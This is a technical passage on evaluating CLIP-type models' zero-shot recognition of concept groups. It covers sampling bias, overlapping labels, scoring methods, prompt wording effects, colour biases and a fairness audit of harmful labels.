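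Testing mostly on typical images can make a group look easier than it is. Suppose a model correctly labels 95% of typical examples and 50% of unusual ones. If 90% of the test images are typical, its accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50%, or 90.5%. If only 40% are typical, its accuracy is 68%.

The effect is probably weaker for textures than for animals, since few people upload a photograph to show that a surface is matte. Part of the gap between Cai and colleagues' scores for animals and textures could therefore come from the search. Typical examples also let models use shortcuts. If nearly all the photographs of chefs show white hats and kitchens, a model can score well by recognising the hat, and we can't infer from its score how it would label a chef in ordinary clothes outside a kitchen.

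Caption writers often leave out what a reader would assume, so "green banana" may be more natural to write than "yellow banana". A colour group built from caption words may therefore contain too many unusual examples.

Pham and colleagues reduced the problem for rare attributes by starting from the attribute. For one such as "playing", which appeared in their data with only a few kinds of object, they looked for related kinds that it might also describe. They then drew random images of these and asked annotators whether the attribute fitted. An image could therefore enter the collection even if nobody had thought the attribute worth mentioning.

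To find out how much a Flickr search inflates the score for the colour group, a tester could draw objects at random from Visual Genome and ask several people to name the main colour of each. The tester could then run the zero-shot test on these objects and on the Flickr photographs, using the same ten labels. If the model did much worse on the random objects, the original score would partly reflect how the researchers had found the photographs. Rendered scenes such as those in CLEVR need no search, because the designer chooses each object's colour, but they lack the clutter of ordinary photographs.

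## What does mutual exclusivity require, and what happens when it fails?

Cai and colleagues' clothing group contains both "shirt" and "tie". Most people who wear a tie also wear a shirt, so if OpenCLIP answers "shirt" for a photograph from the "tie" search, the answer is usually true but still counts as an error. To prevent this, a tester has to make sure that no photograph fits two labels in its group. Whether a photograph does depends on what the labels mean and what else is in the picture.

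### Exclusive meanings and exclusive images

For a group of K labels, let $y_k(x)$ be 1 if label $k$ is true of $x$ and 0 if it is not. Here $x$ is the thing being labelled, which may be a whole photograph, one object in it or a small patch. The group is mutually exclusive if

$$
\sum_{k=1}^{K}y_k(x)\le 1 \quad\text{for every } x
$$

and exhaustive if

$$
\sum_{k=1}^{K}y_k(x)\ge 1 \quad\text{for every } x
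$$

If both conditions hold, exactly one label is true of each $x$. "Cat" and "dog" are exclusive for single animals but not exhaustive, because there are also horses. "Indoors", "outdoors" and "kitchen" are roughly exhaustive for photographs of places but not exclusive, because a kitchen is indoors. The conditions only have to hold for the items in the test, so a tester can repair a group by changing its labels or leaving out the images that break the conditions.

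Nothing is both a cat and a dog, but a photograph can show a cat beside a dog. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) use this difference in *Is CLIP ideal?*, a mathematical analysis of CLIP. They choose object concepts that are "semantically mutually exclusive", so that none is a subclass of another, and consider images that contain two of them. By their definition, an ideal model gives such an image a higher similarity to the name of either object than to the name of an absent one. The definition does not rank the names of the two objects present.

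Under their assumptions, the best embedding for an image with two objects is the sum of the embeddings $a$ and $b$ of two single-object images, rescaled to length 1. Its similarity to either of them is then

$$
\frac{1+a\cdot b}{\lVert a+b\rVert}
$$

An ideal model would therefore place the photograph of the cat and dog equally close to a typical cat picture and a typical dog picture. If the label embeddings lined up with those pictures, "cat" and "dog" would score equally for the photograph.

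Labelling something smaller than the whole image can restore exclusivity. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, work with patches. They treat car, plane and sky as one exclusive group and red and white as another. A photograph of a red car may also show the sky, but a patch of the car's door is only car and only red. In a good set of concept detectors, at most one detector per group should respond to a patch. A patch that covers both the car's roof and the sky above it would still break this condition. A patch of road, which is not car, plane or sky, would not break it, because each detector has its own threshold and none of them has to respond.

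### Why a softmax needs exactly one right answer

The zero-shot test has no such thresholds and counts only the reference label as correct. If two labels are true of the image, it counts one of them as wrong. If none is true, the model has no true answer to choose.

The softmax percentages have the same limitation because they must add up to 100%. Suppose a photograph of a man in a shirt and tie has a similarity of 0.26 to "tie", 0.26 to "shirt" and 0.18 to each of eight other garments. At a scale of 100, "tie" and "shirt" each get 49.9%, which looks like doubt about the tie even though both labels are correct. A change of 0.001 in either similarity would put one label ahead of the other.

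If a photograph shows both a shirt and a tie but is labeled only "tie", any probability that a softmax probe gives to "shirt" raises the probe's training loss.

*Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bayesian Conditional Priors* (2026) acknowledges that the softmax has a bias towards mutual exclusivity that seems unsuited to images with several labels. The paper keeps the softmax because CLIP's contrastive training uses one. If the top label's probability is high enough, the method adjusts the other labels' scores according to how often each occurs together with the top label. A confident "tie" would then raise the score for "shirt". This could help an application that has to list everything in a picture, but it would be misleading in a test of what the model recognises, because the score for "shirt" would also rise for a tie lying on a shop counter.

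When two labels are both true of an image, a model may favor the one for the more prominent object. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) maps which parts of an image contribute to CLIP's score for a word. In one photograph, the map for "motorcycle" also covered the person, while the map for "person" barely covered the person at all. The researchers conclude that CLIP starts with the salient object and encodes its surroundings together with it. A few maps can't establish how common this is, but it would explain why CLIP might label a close-up of a knotted tie "tie" and a portrait of the same man "shirt".

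### Overlaps in the OpenCLIP groups

The labels in Cai and colleagues' groups overlap in several ways, and each should leave a different pattern in the confusion matrix.

| Problem | Examples from the groups | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | fuzzy and furry | In both directions |
| One label implies or favours another | duck and bird, aerial and high angle | Mostly from the narrower label to the broader one |
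| Things seen together | shirt and tie, chair and table | Towards the more prominent thing |
| Graded borders | red, orange and pink | Between neighbouring colours |
| No label fits | a purple flower in the colour group | None visible, because no row of the matrix contains such images |

A teddy bear is both fuzzy and furry, so people could reasonably label a photo of one with either word. The model can't predict which word the tester searched for unless the two searches return different kinds of picture, such as peaches for "fuzzy" and dogs for "furry". In that case it could score well without distinguishing the textures.

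Ducks are birds, so "bird" is a true answer for all 65 duck photographs in the animal group, although "duck" is false for most photographs of birds. "Aerial" and "high angle" overlap only partly. A photograph looking down from an aircraft fits both labels, but an aerial photograph of the horizon does not have a high angle, and a photograph looking down from a balcony is not aerial.

The labels in the object group mostly have exclusive meanings, but the objects often appear together. A single photograph of a café could show seven of the ten: a chair, a table, a phone, a laptop, a bottle, a bag and a cup. OpenCLIP still did well on this group, probably because a Flickr search favours typical photographs of each object. It might do much worse with the same labels on ordinary photographs of cafés.

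Colours shade into one another, and two people may disagree about whether a coral-coloured dress is orange or pink. Researchers can impose sharp borders when they create the images themselves. In a separate experiment with rendered scenes, Cai and colleagues had each object's exact colour value, which a Flickr photograph does not provide, and converted it into one of up to ten colour names. These names are mutually exclusive by construction, although the borders between them may not be where most people would put them.

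Purple is missing from the ten colours. This did not affect the OpenCLIP score because every photograph came from a search for one of the ten labels and so had a reference label. The gap would matter if someone used the labels on photographs chosen in another way.

In the October 2026 version of their paper, Cai and colleagues say that their comparison does not separate caption frequency from other differences between groups, including label ambiguity. We can estimate how much of a low score such ambiguity could explain.

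### How far overlap can lower the score

Imagine a group of ten labels with 100 images each and a model that makes no mistakes except where labels overlap. Suppose two of the labels are synonyms, and the model divides its answers evenly between them. Each synonym then has 50 correct predictions, 50 missed images and 50 images that belong to the other. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5, and macro-F1 is

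$$
\frac{8\times 1+2\times 0.5}{10}=0.90
$$

Macro-F1 is highest when the model splits its answers evenly between the two synonyms, and lower when it favours one. If the model always used the same synonym, that label would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, while the other would have an F1 of zero. Macro-F1 would fall to 0.87, although accuracy would still be 90%.

For the shirt and tie, suppose the model calls 60 of the 100 "tie" images "shirt". "Tie" keeps a precision of 1, but its recall falls to 0.4, so its F1 is 0.57. "Shirt" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 100/160, or 0.625, so its F1 is 0.77. Macro-F1 is

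$$
\frac{8+0.57+0.77}{10}\approx 0.93
$$

A shirt may be visible in all 60 images, in which case none of the model's answers about them is false. The model could not score above 0.90 on the synonyms, but here it could raise its score from 0.93 to 1 by answering "tie" whenever a tie is visible. That would work only because the tester happened to search for the tie.

A single overlapping pair thus lowers the score by about a tenth, which is far too little to explain the gap between OpenCLIP's strong groups, above 65%, and the weakest, below 40%. Larger overlaps lower it more. If a model always finds the right family but guesses within it, as in the earlier example of nine labels in three families, the F1 values in each family add up to 1, so macro-F1 for $K$ labels in $g$ families is $g/K$. For an otherwise perfect model to score as low as 0.40 on ten labels, the labels would have to form only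 four families.

This is plausible for the textures. They could be grouped into five families: glossy, smooth, silky and slippery; rough and grainy; fuzzy and furry; matte; and wrinkled. That would give a score of 0.50. The grouping is loose, since a glossy car is not silky, but a photograph can also show textures from different families, such as a wrinkled matte cloth, which would lower the score further. Overlap could therefore explain much of a poor texture score, though it can't explain much of a poor score for labels that are clearly distinct.

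### What relabelling ImageNet revealed

ImageNet researchers faced the same problem on a larger scale. Each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's standard test set came with one label from a list of 1,000 classes. ImageNet's makers searched the web for each class, then asked people whether the class was present in the photographs. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, point out that a label can seem plausible when people see it alone and wrong when they see the alternatives. For example, one photograph labelled "quill" shows a feather boa. Cai and colleagues could have made the same kind of mistake when they reviewed their Flickr photographs.

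Beyer and colleagues used predictions from six image classifiers to propose further labels. If all six predictions matched the original label, the researchers kept it. This left 24,889 photographs for people to check. Five annotators saw each one with up to eight candidate labels at a time and answered yes, no or maybe for every label. The researchers then combined the answers using a statistical model that estimates how often each annotator errs. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs, while the other 3,163 had none.

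About 29% of the photographs that Beyer and colleagues re-annotated contained several objects or belonged to a class with a synonym among ImageNet's classes. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "laptop" and "notebook". They proposed a score called ReaL accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if it matches any of the photograph's valid labels. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, scored 76.1% on the original labels and 82.9% on the new ones. ReaL accuracy leaves out photographs without a label, which may account for part of the increase.

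They also calculated what a model would score on the original labels if it always chose at random among the valid ones. For a class with $n$ images, where image $i$ has $m_i$ valid labels, the expected accuracy is

$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{m_i}
$$

For "desktop computer" this is only about 30%, because most of the photographs also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, yet two of the strongest models reached 71%. Beyer and colleagues infer that these models had learned which object ImageNet's labels tend to name. A zero-shot model has not been trained on the tester's labels, but it could benefit from a similar effect. The captions it was trained on and the words on Flickr both come from people describing pictures on the web, who may tend to mention the same object.

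*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports a parallel study in which annotators chose one label for each distinct object in 10,000 of the photographs. The labels were still mutually exclusive for each object, though a photograph could have several.

Later counts vary with the procedure and the classes. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes an earlier relabelling of 40% of the test set, which found several valid labels for just over 21% of photographs. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which covers 625 of the classes, reports several valid labels for roughly 40% of photographs and none for another 5%. Its annotators saw the 20 labels a model rated most likely, which reminded them of classes they might have forgotten but may also have influenced their answers. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) covers all 50,000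 photographs and reports several valid labels for 33.3%, no valid label for 3.8% and an incorrect original label for about 12%.

These rates do not carry over to the OpenCLIP groups, because a list of 1,000 classes has far more chances for overlap than a list of ten, and grouping by kind removes some of them. But the error is likely to be in the same direction. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) cites a study of the errors that models still made on ImageNet photographs with several labels. Nearly half of these apparent errors were other valid labels. About 40% were mistakes that human reviewers could readily identify, so multiple labels did not account for all of the apparent errors.

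### Cropping the image or naming the object

If a photograph shows several things, the tester can crop it to the one being asked about. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) gives the example of a photograph labelled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence. A crop around the ox removes most of the competing objects. However, a crop around a tie will usually still include the shirt behind it, and cropping doesn't help with synonyms or with colours near the border between two colour categories.

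Cropping also requires someone to draw the boxes, and it removes context that the model may use. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, classifiers trained on ImageNet labels lost up to 33% of their accuracy on such crops, while multimodal language models, which answer questions about images in words, lost much less. A CLIP-type model that encodes objects together with their surroundings might also lose a lot. A tester who wants to use crops should therefore compare scores on cropped and uncropped versions of some photographs that contain only one candidate, where any drop must come from the cropping.

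For attributes such as colour, an easier option is to name the object in the text, using "a red car" and "a blue car" as the candidates instead of "red" and "blue". This makes clear to a human reader which object's colour is in question, but it may not work with CLIP. If a blue car stands beside a red bus, the picture contains something red and a car, so both "red" and "car" match it.

Kang and colleagues argue that this weakness comes from the models' design. They prove that, in a simplified setting, no model that compares embeddings by cosine similarity can represent both the basic content of images and which attribute belongs to which object. The proof treats the sum of many embeddings as approximately zero, and it doesn't predict how often a real model will get the colour of the car wrong. But it means that a low score with such prompts could come from a failure to connect the colour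 to the car, even if the model recognises both colours.

### Accepting several labels

The tester can leave the images and texts unchanged and count every true label as correct, as ReaL accuracy does. This handles synonyms, implied labels and things seen together, and it can also help with graded colours if people accept both "orange" and "pink" for the coral dress. The main drawback is the amount of annotation. Beyer and colleagues needed five annotators for each of 37,988 tasks, or almost 190,000 responses. A group test is easier to annotate because annotators can see all ten labels at once. For the roughly 10,000 photographs in the OpenCLIP test, five annotators per photograph would give about 50,000 responses.

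More generous scoring also makes guessing more successful. If two of ten labels are valid for the average photograph, a random answer is right 20% of the time instead of 10%. Always guessing a common object can work even better. If a shirt is visible in 70% of the clothing photographs, a model that always answers "shirt" would be right 70% of the time. The tester should report this baseline and give the strict score beside the generous one, because the difference between the two scores shows how many apparent errors were true answers.

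A tester can also give partial credit according to the distance between two labels in a hierarchy. In a tree of animals, "duck" is directly below "bird" and further from "zebra", so calling a duck a bird earns more credit than calling it a zebra. If an answer $d$ steps from the reference label earns $1/(1+d)$, "bird" earns 0.5 for a duck, which is too little for a true answer. The formula also gives 0.5 to the false answer "duck" for a photograph of a sparrow with the reference label "bird". Textures and emotions have no agreed tree. A tree does not help with shirts and ties, because those labels are confused when the two things appear together, and "socks" may be just as close to "shirt" in the tree as "tie" is.

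### Yes-or-no tests and "none of these"

A more thorough change is to test each label separately. A sigmoid function turns the similarity $s_k$ for one label into a probability without reference to the others:

$$
p_k=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_k/\tau+b_k)}}
$$

The number $b_k$ sets the threshold, which is a similarity of 0.24 when the scale is 100 and $b_k=-24$ for every label. In the earlier example, "shirt" and "tie" would each get 88%, and the other eight garments less than 1%. A high score for one label no longer lowers the others, so the labels need to be neither exclusive nor exhaustive. Eschner and colleagues note that seven concepts are in theory enough to tell 100 images apart, because each can be present or absent and $2^7$ is 128, whereas seven exclusive and exhaustive labels can only sort the images into seven classes.

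CLIP's training does not provide the thresholds, so the tester has to set them with labelled images, which means the test is no longer strictly zero-shot. The tester can avoid thresholds by using a ranking test like the one Eschner and colleagues used. For a trained probe, the tester can replace the softmax with a sigmoid for each label. Beyer and colleagues made this change when training ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and its ReaL accuracy rose from 82.9% to 83.9% under one training schedule.

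Yes-or-no tests do not check whether a model can tell two labels apart. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) allows several concepts per image and looks for directions in the model's representation that separate images with a concept from images without it. In each of two OpenAI models, a single direction did this for meshed, flecked and perforated textures. A model could pass all three yes-or-no tests using that direction and still be unable to tell a meshed surface from a perforated one. A forced choice between the two would reveal this if each image showed only one of the two textures.

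CLIP embeds "none of these" like any other text, and nothing makes that embedding close to images that the other labels fail to describe, so adding the phrase to the candidate set doesn't reliably make a group exhaustive. CLIP also handles negation poorly in general. Kang and colleagues report that a CLIP-based search for "not a yellow coat" returns yellow coats. Requiring a minimum similarity for the winning label is a better way to let the model reject the whole list. The tester then has to include images that fit no label, such as purple flowers in the colour test, and report how many of them the model rejects and how many valid images it rejects by mistake.

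### Human agreement as a ceiling

Better scoring can't resolve some disagreements, because people disagree too. The tester can measure this by having people choose one of the same ten labels for each of the same photographs, then scoring their answers against the reference labels as the model's were scored. This method covers every kind of overlap at once, and the tester doesn't have to decide which labels are synonyms. It doesn't show whether a particular answer was true, and it needs several people per photograph to give a stable figure.

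The choice of annotators also matters. Beyer and colleagues found that non-experts often could not distinguish closely related classes. For animal images, they counted the original ImageNet label as a sixth vote because its makers had drawn on expert websites. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, a language model alone did better than crowd annotators without substantial training or expertise, and people working with a language model did better than either. Low agreement among untrained people may mean only that they don't know the subject, as with the cat and dog breeds on which CLIP far outscored them. There are no experts to ask about "fuzzy" and "furry", so ordinary speakers' agreement is the best available standard.

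## How much does the result depend on the labels and prompts offered?

Two studies seem to disagree about whether CLIP recognises attributes such as the colour of a bird's wing. In *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?*, Yun, Bhalla and colleagues (2022) tested attributes chosen by bird experts and concluded that CLIP had not learned them in a form people could interpret. In *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, Menon and Vondrick (2022) had a language model describe objects and found that the descriptions, many of them about colours and shapes, helped CLIP classify images. Differences in how the two teams worded their prompts explain much of the disagreement.

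### Two tests of attributes

Yun and colleagues used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 312 attributes in 28 groups such as throat colour and wing shape. They computed CLIP's similarity between each photograph and a prompt for each attribute, such as "a photo of bird whose bill shape is needle". They then trained a linear classifier to predict the species from these 312 similarities. The classifier was right 52.6% of the time, so the similarities held a lot of information about the species.

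To test whether the classifier used the attributes as a person would, they replaced CLIP's similarity scores with the true attributes, 1 for present and 0 for absent. Accuracy fell to 8.0%, although the true values should have helped if the classifier had learned that a red-winged blackbird is black and red. A classifier trained on the true attributes reached 98.0%. One possible reason for the drop is that CLIP's score for "green" partly reflects the leaves behind the bird.

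The figure of 8.0% probably makes CLIP look worse than it is. The classifier had learned from similarities, so a row of zeros and ones was unlike anything in its training data. When the researchers inserted only the ones and kept CLIP's scores for the absent attributes, accuracy was 32.9%. They also gave every bird of a species the same attributes, although a female may lack the male's colours. On MIT-States, a collection of photographs with labels such as "ripe apple", inserting the true values raised the best accuracy on combinations not seen in training from 27.9% to 66.0%.

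Menon and Vondrick asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which features help to distinguish each category in a photo. They turned each feature into a prompt that also contained the category's name, such as "California Gull, which has a long, black tail". The score of category $j$ for image $x$ is the average similarity over its set of prompts $D_j$:

$$
f_j(x)=\frac{1}{|D_j|}\sum_{d\in D_j}s(x,d)
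$$

### Removing the object's name

If every prompt for the California gull contains the bird's name, they can all have a high similarity to the image because CLIP recognises the bird, whether or not it recognises the tail. Zang, Yun and colleagues (2024) tested this on nine datasets in *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts*, which shares two authors with the earlier bird study. They first shuffled the descriptions, so that a gull might get those of another bird, and then removed the names. The table gives the zero-shot accuracy, in per cent, for five of the datasets.

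| Dataset | Name only | Name and its own descriptions | Name and shuffled descriptions | Descriptions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 71.6 | 75.0 | 70.1 | 22.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten everyday categories) | 96.2 | 96.6 | 95.0 | 70.7 |
| CUB | 63.1 | 63.5 | 62.1 | 5.3 |
| Flowers | 77.4 | 78.9 | 78.7 | 7.0 |
| Oxford Pets | 93.5 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 6.4 |

Averaged over nine datasets, shuffling the descriptions lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Removing the names lowered it by 26 to 89 points. The descriptions helped on ImageNet, where shuffling them lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, but on most of the datasets accuracy depended almost entirely on the names. An improvement in classification is therefore poor evidence that CLIP recognises the attributes in the prompts.

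CLIP may still recognize attributes even though it scores low on prompts without names. Many gulls have a white belly, so even perfect recognition of that feature would not identify the species. Other descriptions, such as "a nocturnal bird", refer to things a photograph cannot show. Zang and colleagues also suspect that the experts' wording in the earlier study, such as "crested head pattern", was a poor fit for CLIP. Menon and Vondrick's prompts could thus overstate how well CLIP recognizes attributes, and those of Yun and colleagues could understate it.

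### Choosing concepts that CLIP recognises

Zang and colleagues then looked for concepts that apply to many kinds of object and that CLIP can recognise without a name. They extracted objects from the captions of Conceptual Captions, a set of three million images with text, and asked GPT-3 for visual features of each object. For every candidate concept $c$ they compared two variables. $X$ is CLIP's similarity between the concept and an image, and $Y$ is 1 if GPT-3 considers the concept relevant to the object in the caption and 0 if not. They ranked the concepts by the mutual information of the two, which measures how much one variable reveals about the other:

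$$
I(c)=\sum_{y}\sum_{x}P(x,y)\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}
$$

Suppose GPT-3 marks "white belly" as relevant to 20 of 100 images, and we sort CLIP's similarities into high and low. If the similarities are high for exactly those 20 images, the mutual information is 0.50 with natural logarithms. If they are high for a fifth of the relevant images and a fifth of the others, the mutual information is zero. Mutual information doesn't depend on the direction of the relationship, so a concept with low similarities for exactly the 20 relevant images would also score 0.50.

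For each dataset, the researchers kept as many concepts as there were classes, or twice as many, and trained a linear classifier on CLIP's scores for them. With 200 concepts, it identified 83.2% of the CUB birds, compared with 79.7% and 77.5% for two earlier methods. It beat both on all nine datasets and with both numbers of concepts. But in the study by Yun and colleagues, scores that did not match their labels had also helped classification, so accuracy doesn't show whether the concepts mean what their names suggest.

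The human evaluation is more informative. Zang and colleagues showed paid annotators correctly classified photographs, together with the concepts that had contributed most to each result. On CUB, 67.3% of these concepts described the photograph, compared with 24.2% of concepts picked at random from GPT-3's suggestions. Three people judged each item, and pairs agreed 69.4% of the time on average, which is not very high for judgements of this kind. The evaluation left out misclassified photographs, for which the concepts may fit less well. The researchers also repeated the test of feeding in true attributes, using attributes derived from GPT-3's knowledge of each species, and got an accuracy of 44.6% instead of 3.6%.

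These results make it likely that CLIP recognises some attributes without help from the object's name. They don't show what share of attributes it recognises, because the method selects attributes on which CLIP's scores already agree with GPT-3's. A tester who built a concept group this way would probably report a higher score than one who took ten attributes from a bird guide.

### Parts that the photograph doesn't show

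Even if a prompt doesn't name the object in a picture, the object can still affect the score. CLIP could give "yellow legs" a high similarity to any photograph of a gull, even if the legs are under water, because the words often occur with gulls. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin et al., 2025) investigates such errors, which it calls concept hallucination. A concept bottleneck model scores an image for a list of concepts and then predicts the class only from those scores, so that people can read the scores as an explanation. CLIP can supply the scores without annotated examples, but the explanation is false if it lists things that the image doesn't contain.

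The researchers picked a part, such as a tail, and compared photographs from one class that showed it with photographs from the same class that did not. They also included photographs from another class that lacks the part. The table gives the average similarity between each set of photographs and the part's name, in hundredths.

| Dataset | Same class, part visible | Same class, part not visible | Other class, part not visible |
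|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |
| MonumAI (architectural styles) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |

The class made a much larger difference than the part itself. The photographs without the part had the higher average in 50% of the comparisons for CUB, the rate expected by chance, and in 40% for the other two datasets. A classifier could therefore cite "tail" in its explanation for a bird whose tail is behind a branch.

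Parts are a hard case because almost every member of a class has the same ones. A mug's colour is much harder to predict from its class, so guessing from the class would help CLIP less.

### Descriptions with no visual content

Some wordings raise accuracy without describing anything in the picture. In *If CLIP Could Talk*, Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024) trained a language model to write descriptions with the highest possible similarity to images of a given class. They did this for CLIP and six similar models on six datasets. In 33 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset, the new descriptions gave higher accuracy than a standard set of 80 templates.

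The researchers then had ChatGPT sort the descriptions, and its sorting matched their own judgements on about 86% of a sample. In 26 of the 33 successful cases, much or nearly all of the improvement came from descriptions that gave no information about the object, such as an invitation to click on its photo. Informative descriptions helped on their own in 19 cases. In 15 of these, a large part of the benefit came from non-visual facts, such as a plant's family or an animal's habitat.

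CLIP's accuracy on flowers rose from 63.3% with the standard templates to 73.7% with the new descriptions. The uninformative descriptions alone gave 72.2%, those about appearance gave 66.9%, and those with other kinds of information gave 73.5%. A prompt with an invitation to click also contains the flower's name, so the result doesn't show that CLIP can identify a flower from the invitation alone. The extra words may make the prompt more like the text that accompanied flower photographs in the training data. Habitat can also be visible, since a photograph of a water plant often shows water.

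A prompt change that helps one model may not help another. On a set of dog breeds, adding "Click to enlarge" to an ordinary prompt raised the accuracy of SigLIP, a CLIP-type model, from 77.2% to 78.2%, while CLIP's accuracy fell from 58.5% to 58.3%. These differences are small, but if two models are a point apart, the choice of prompt could determine which one scores higher.

### Purple lemons

Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) found in *When are Lemons Purple?* that naming an object in the prompt to ask about its colour can make CLIP almost always wrong when the picture contains more than one object. They made 494 images by placing photographs of two different fruits or vegetables side by side on a white background. For a picture with a lemon and an eggplant, they used the prompt "In this picture, the color of the lemon is" and offered five colours as endings.

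With a single object and a prompt that called it "the object", CLIP chose the right colour 92.9% of the time. With two objects, it was right only 1.1% of the time, below the chance level of 20%. In 93.2% of cases it chose the colour of the other object, for example calling a lemon purple when it was shown with an eggplant. The researchers call this concept association bias. They suggest that CLIP treats images and texts as loose collections of concepts and gives the highest score to the text that accounts for most of what is in the picture. Since "lemon" already implies yellow, adding "purple" lets the text account for the eggplant too.

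A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Let $l$ and $e$ be embeddings of length 1 for a lemon and an eggplant, at right angles to each other, and let the picture of both point in the direction $l+e$. Suppose "yellow" points the same way as $l$ and "purple" the same way as $e$. A text that combines "yellow" and "lemon" then points along $l$, and one that combines "purple" and "lemon" points along $l+e$. Their cosine similarities to the picture are

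$$
\frac{l\cdot(l+e)}{\lVert l+e\rVert}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\approx 0.71
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\frac{(l+e)\cdot(l+e)}{\lVert l+e\rVert^2}=1
$$

The false description scores higher. If the lemon were red and the eggplant green, neither name would suggest a colour that appears in the picture, so "red lemon" and "green lemon" would score the same. The researchers found roughly this when they generated pictures with unnatural colours: CLIP gave the colour of the object in question 43.6% of the time and the other object's colour 51.7% of the time.

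The bias also appeared with other prompts, including a meaningless string of words and a sentence containing "not". It was strong in nine versions of CLIP with image encoders of different sizes. In a related test with a prompt that mentioned no object, CLIP gave the colour of the left-hand object 61.7% of the time, although some pairs of objects shared a colour. CLIP can therefore do worse when the prompt names the object than when it doesn't.

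The fruit pictures are artificial, so Yamada and colleagues also examined 100 of CLIP's wrong answers to colour questions about ordinary photographs, and about half fitted the same pattern. OFA, a model that produces text instead of comparing two embeddings, was right for 85.5% of the two-object fruit pictures and gave the other colour for 7.8%, so the failure is not common to all models that combine images and text. Trained probes can test whether a CLIP image embedding still contains the information about which colour belongs to which object.

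### White, grey and black

Some colours also have an advantage over others. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) rendered 440,000 images, each with one shape on a plain background, and used CLIP to identify the shape's colour. They combined eight shapes, eleven background colours and ten shape colours that differed from the background, with 500 variations of size, position and rotation for each combination. In this table, "neutral" means white, grey or black.

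| Object | Background | Answered with the object's colour | Answered with the background's colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | neutral | 73.69% | 24.88% |
| coloured | neutral | 92.85% | 4.61% |
| coloured | coloured | 83.41% | 16.50% |
| neutral | coloured | 0.15% | 99.83% |

The first row shows that CLIP can connect "white", "grey" and "black" with the right shapes, but it almost never chooses these labels when a coloured area is also present. When the researchers asked for the background's colour instead, CLIP was right for only 5.46% of neutral backgrounds with a coloured shape on them. Its accuracy on the object question, weighted by the number of images in each row, is about 67%. Reported alone, this average would hide an almost complete failure on more than a fifth of the images.

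The wording of the prompt did matter when both areas were coloured. CLIP gave the background's colour 78.62% of the time when the prompt was just the colour name, but gave the object's colour 83.41% of the time when the prompt was about the object. It did much better here than with the fruits, possibly because the word "object" doesn't imply a colour the way "lemon" does.

Cai and colleagues' colour group contains black and white alongside red, orange and pink. In a test on ordinary photographs, CLIP might therefore label a white van in front of a green hedge "green", which would count as an error for "white", although it would label the same van correctly against a grey wall. A tester could check for this in the confusion matrix, where the rows for white, grey and black would contain many errors and their columns would contain few predictions.

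Writing in the image can override colour. Arias and colleagues also rendered colour words in the wrong colour, such as "red" in blue letters. On a white background, CLIP's answer matched the written word 81.1% of the time and the colour of the letters 16.7% of the time. On coloured backgrounds, the share of answers that matched the written word ranged from 59.5% to 85.2% across five prompts, while the share that matched the colour of the letters never exceeded 2.4%.

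### Adding "child" to the labels

The other labels offered affect a result even if the images and prompt wording stay the same. Radford and colleagues, and Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues in *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), report an audit of 10,000 portraits from FairFace, a collection designed to balance age, gender and race. The candidate labels were 14 combinations of race and gender, such as "black woman", plus three crime-related labels ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human ones ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan").

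CLIP gave one of the non-human labels to 4.9% of the portraits. The rate was 14.4% for Black people and at most 7.6% for any other group. It gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. The rate of crime-related labels ranged from 1.3% for East Asian people to 24.9% for White people.

People under 20 received the harmful labels most often, so the auditors added the label "child" and repeated the test. Among those aged 10 to 19, the share given a crime-related or non-human label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. The share hardly changed for adults. For people in their thirties, for example, it went from 13.9% to 13.4%.

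The new label didn't change CLIP or any of the existing similarities. When a tester adds a label, each image either keeps its old label or moves to the new one, because a label that scored below "thief" before will still score below it. Adding neutral labels can therefore only lower the rate of harmful labels or leave it unchanged, and adding enough of them could bring it close to zero. Someone who later used CLIP with a shorter list would get the harmful labels again.

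*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) later tested two of its best CLIP-type models on FairFace and a second collection of faces. At most 0.1% of any subgroup received a non-human label, but a significant proportion received a crime-related one. *DataComp* tested the two kinds of harmful label separately, whereas the 2021 audit had offered both at once. Removing the crime-related labels could not have lowered the non-human rate, so it cannot explain why that rate was so much lower than in 2021. The crime-related rates are harder to compare, because removing the non-human labels could have raised them.

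The number of labels also affects results for harmless groups of concepts. Agarwal and colleagues asked CLIP to name celebrities in photographs. The best version was right 59.2% of the time with 100 names to choose from, 43.3% with 1,000 and 42.2% with 2,000. The probability threshold for including a label can also change the result. When they asked CLIP to label photographs of members of the US Congress from a list of 300 occupations, the most probable labels included "lawmaker" and "legislator" for both sexes. Lowering the threshold from 4% to 0.5% added labels that a report of only the most probable ones would have missed, including "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

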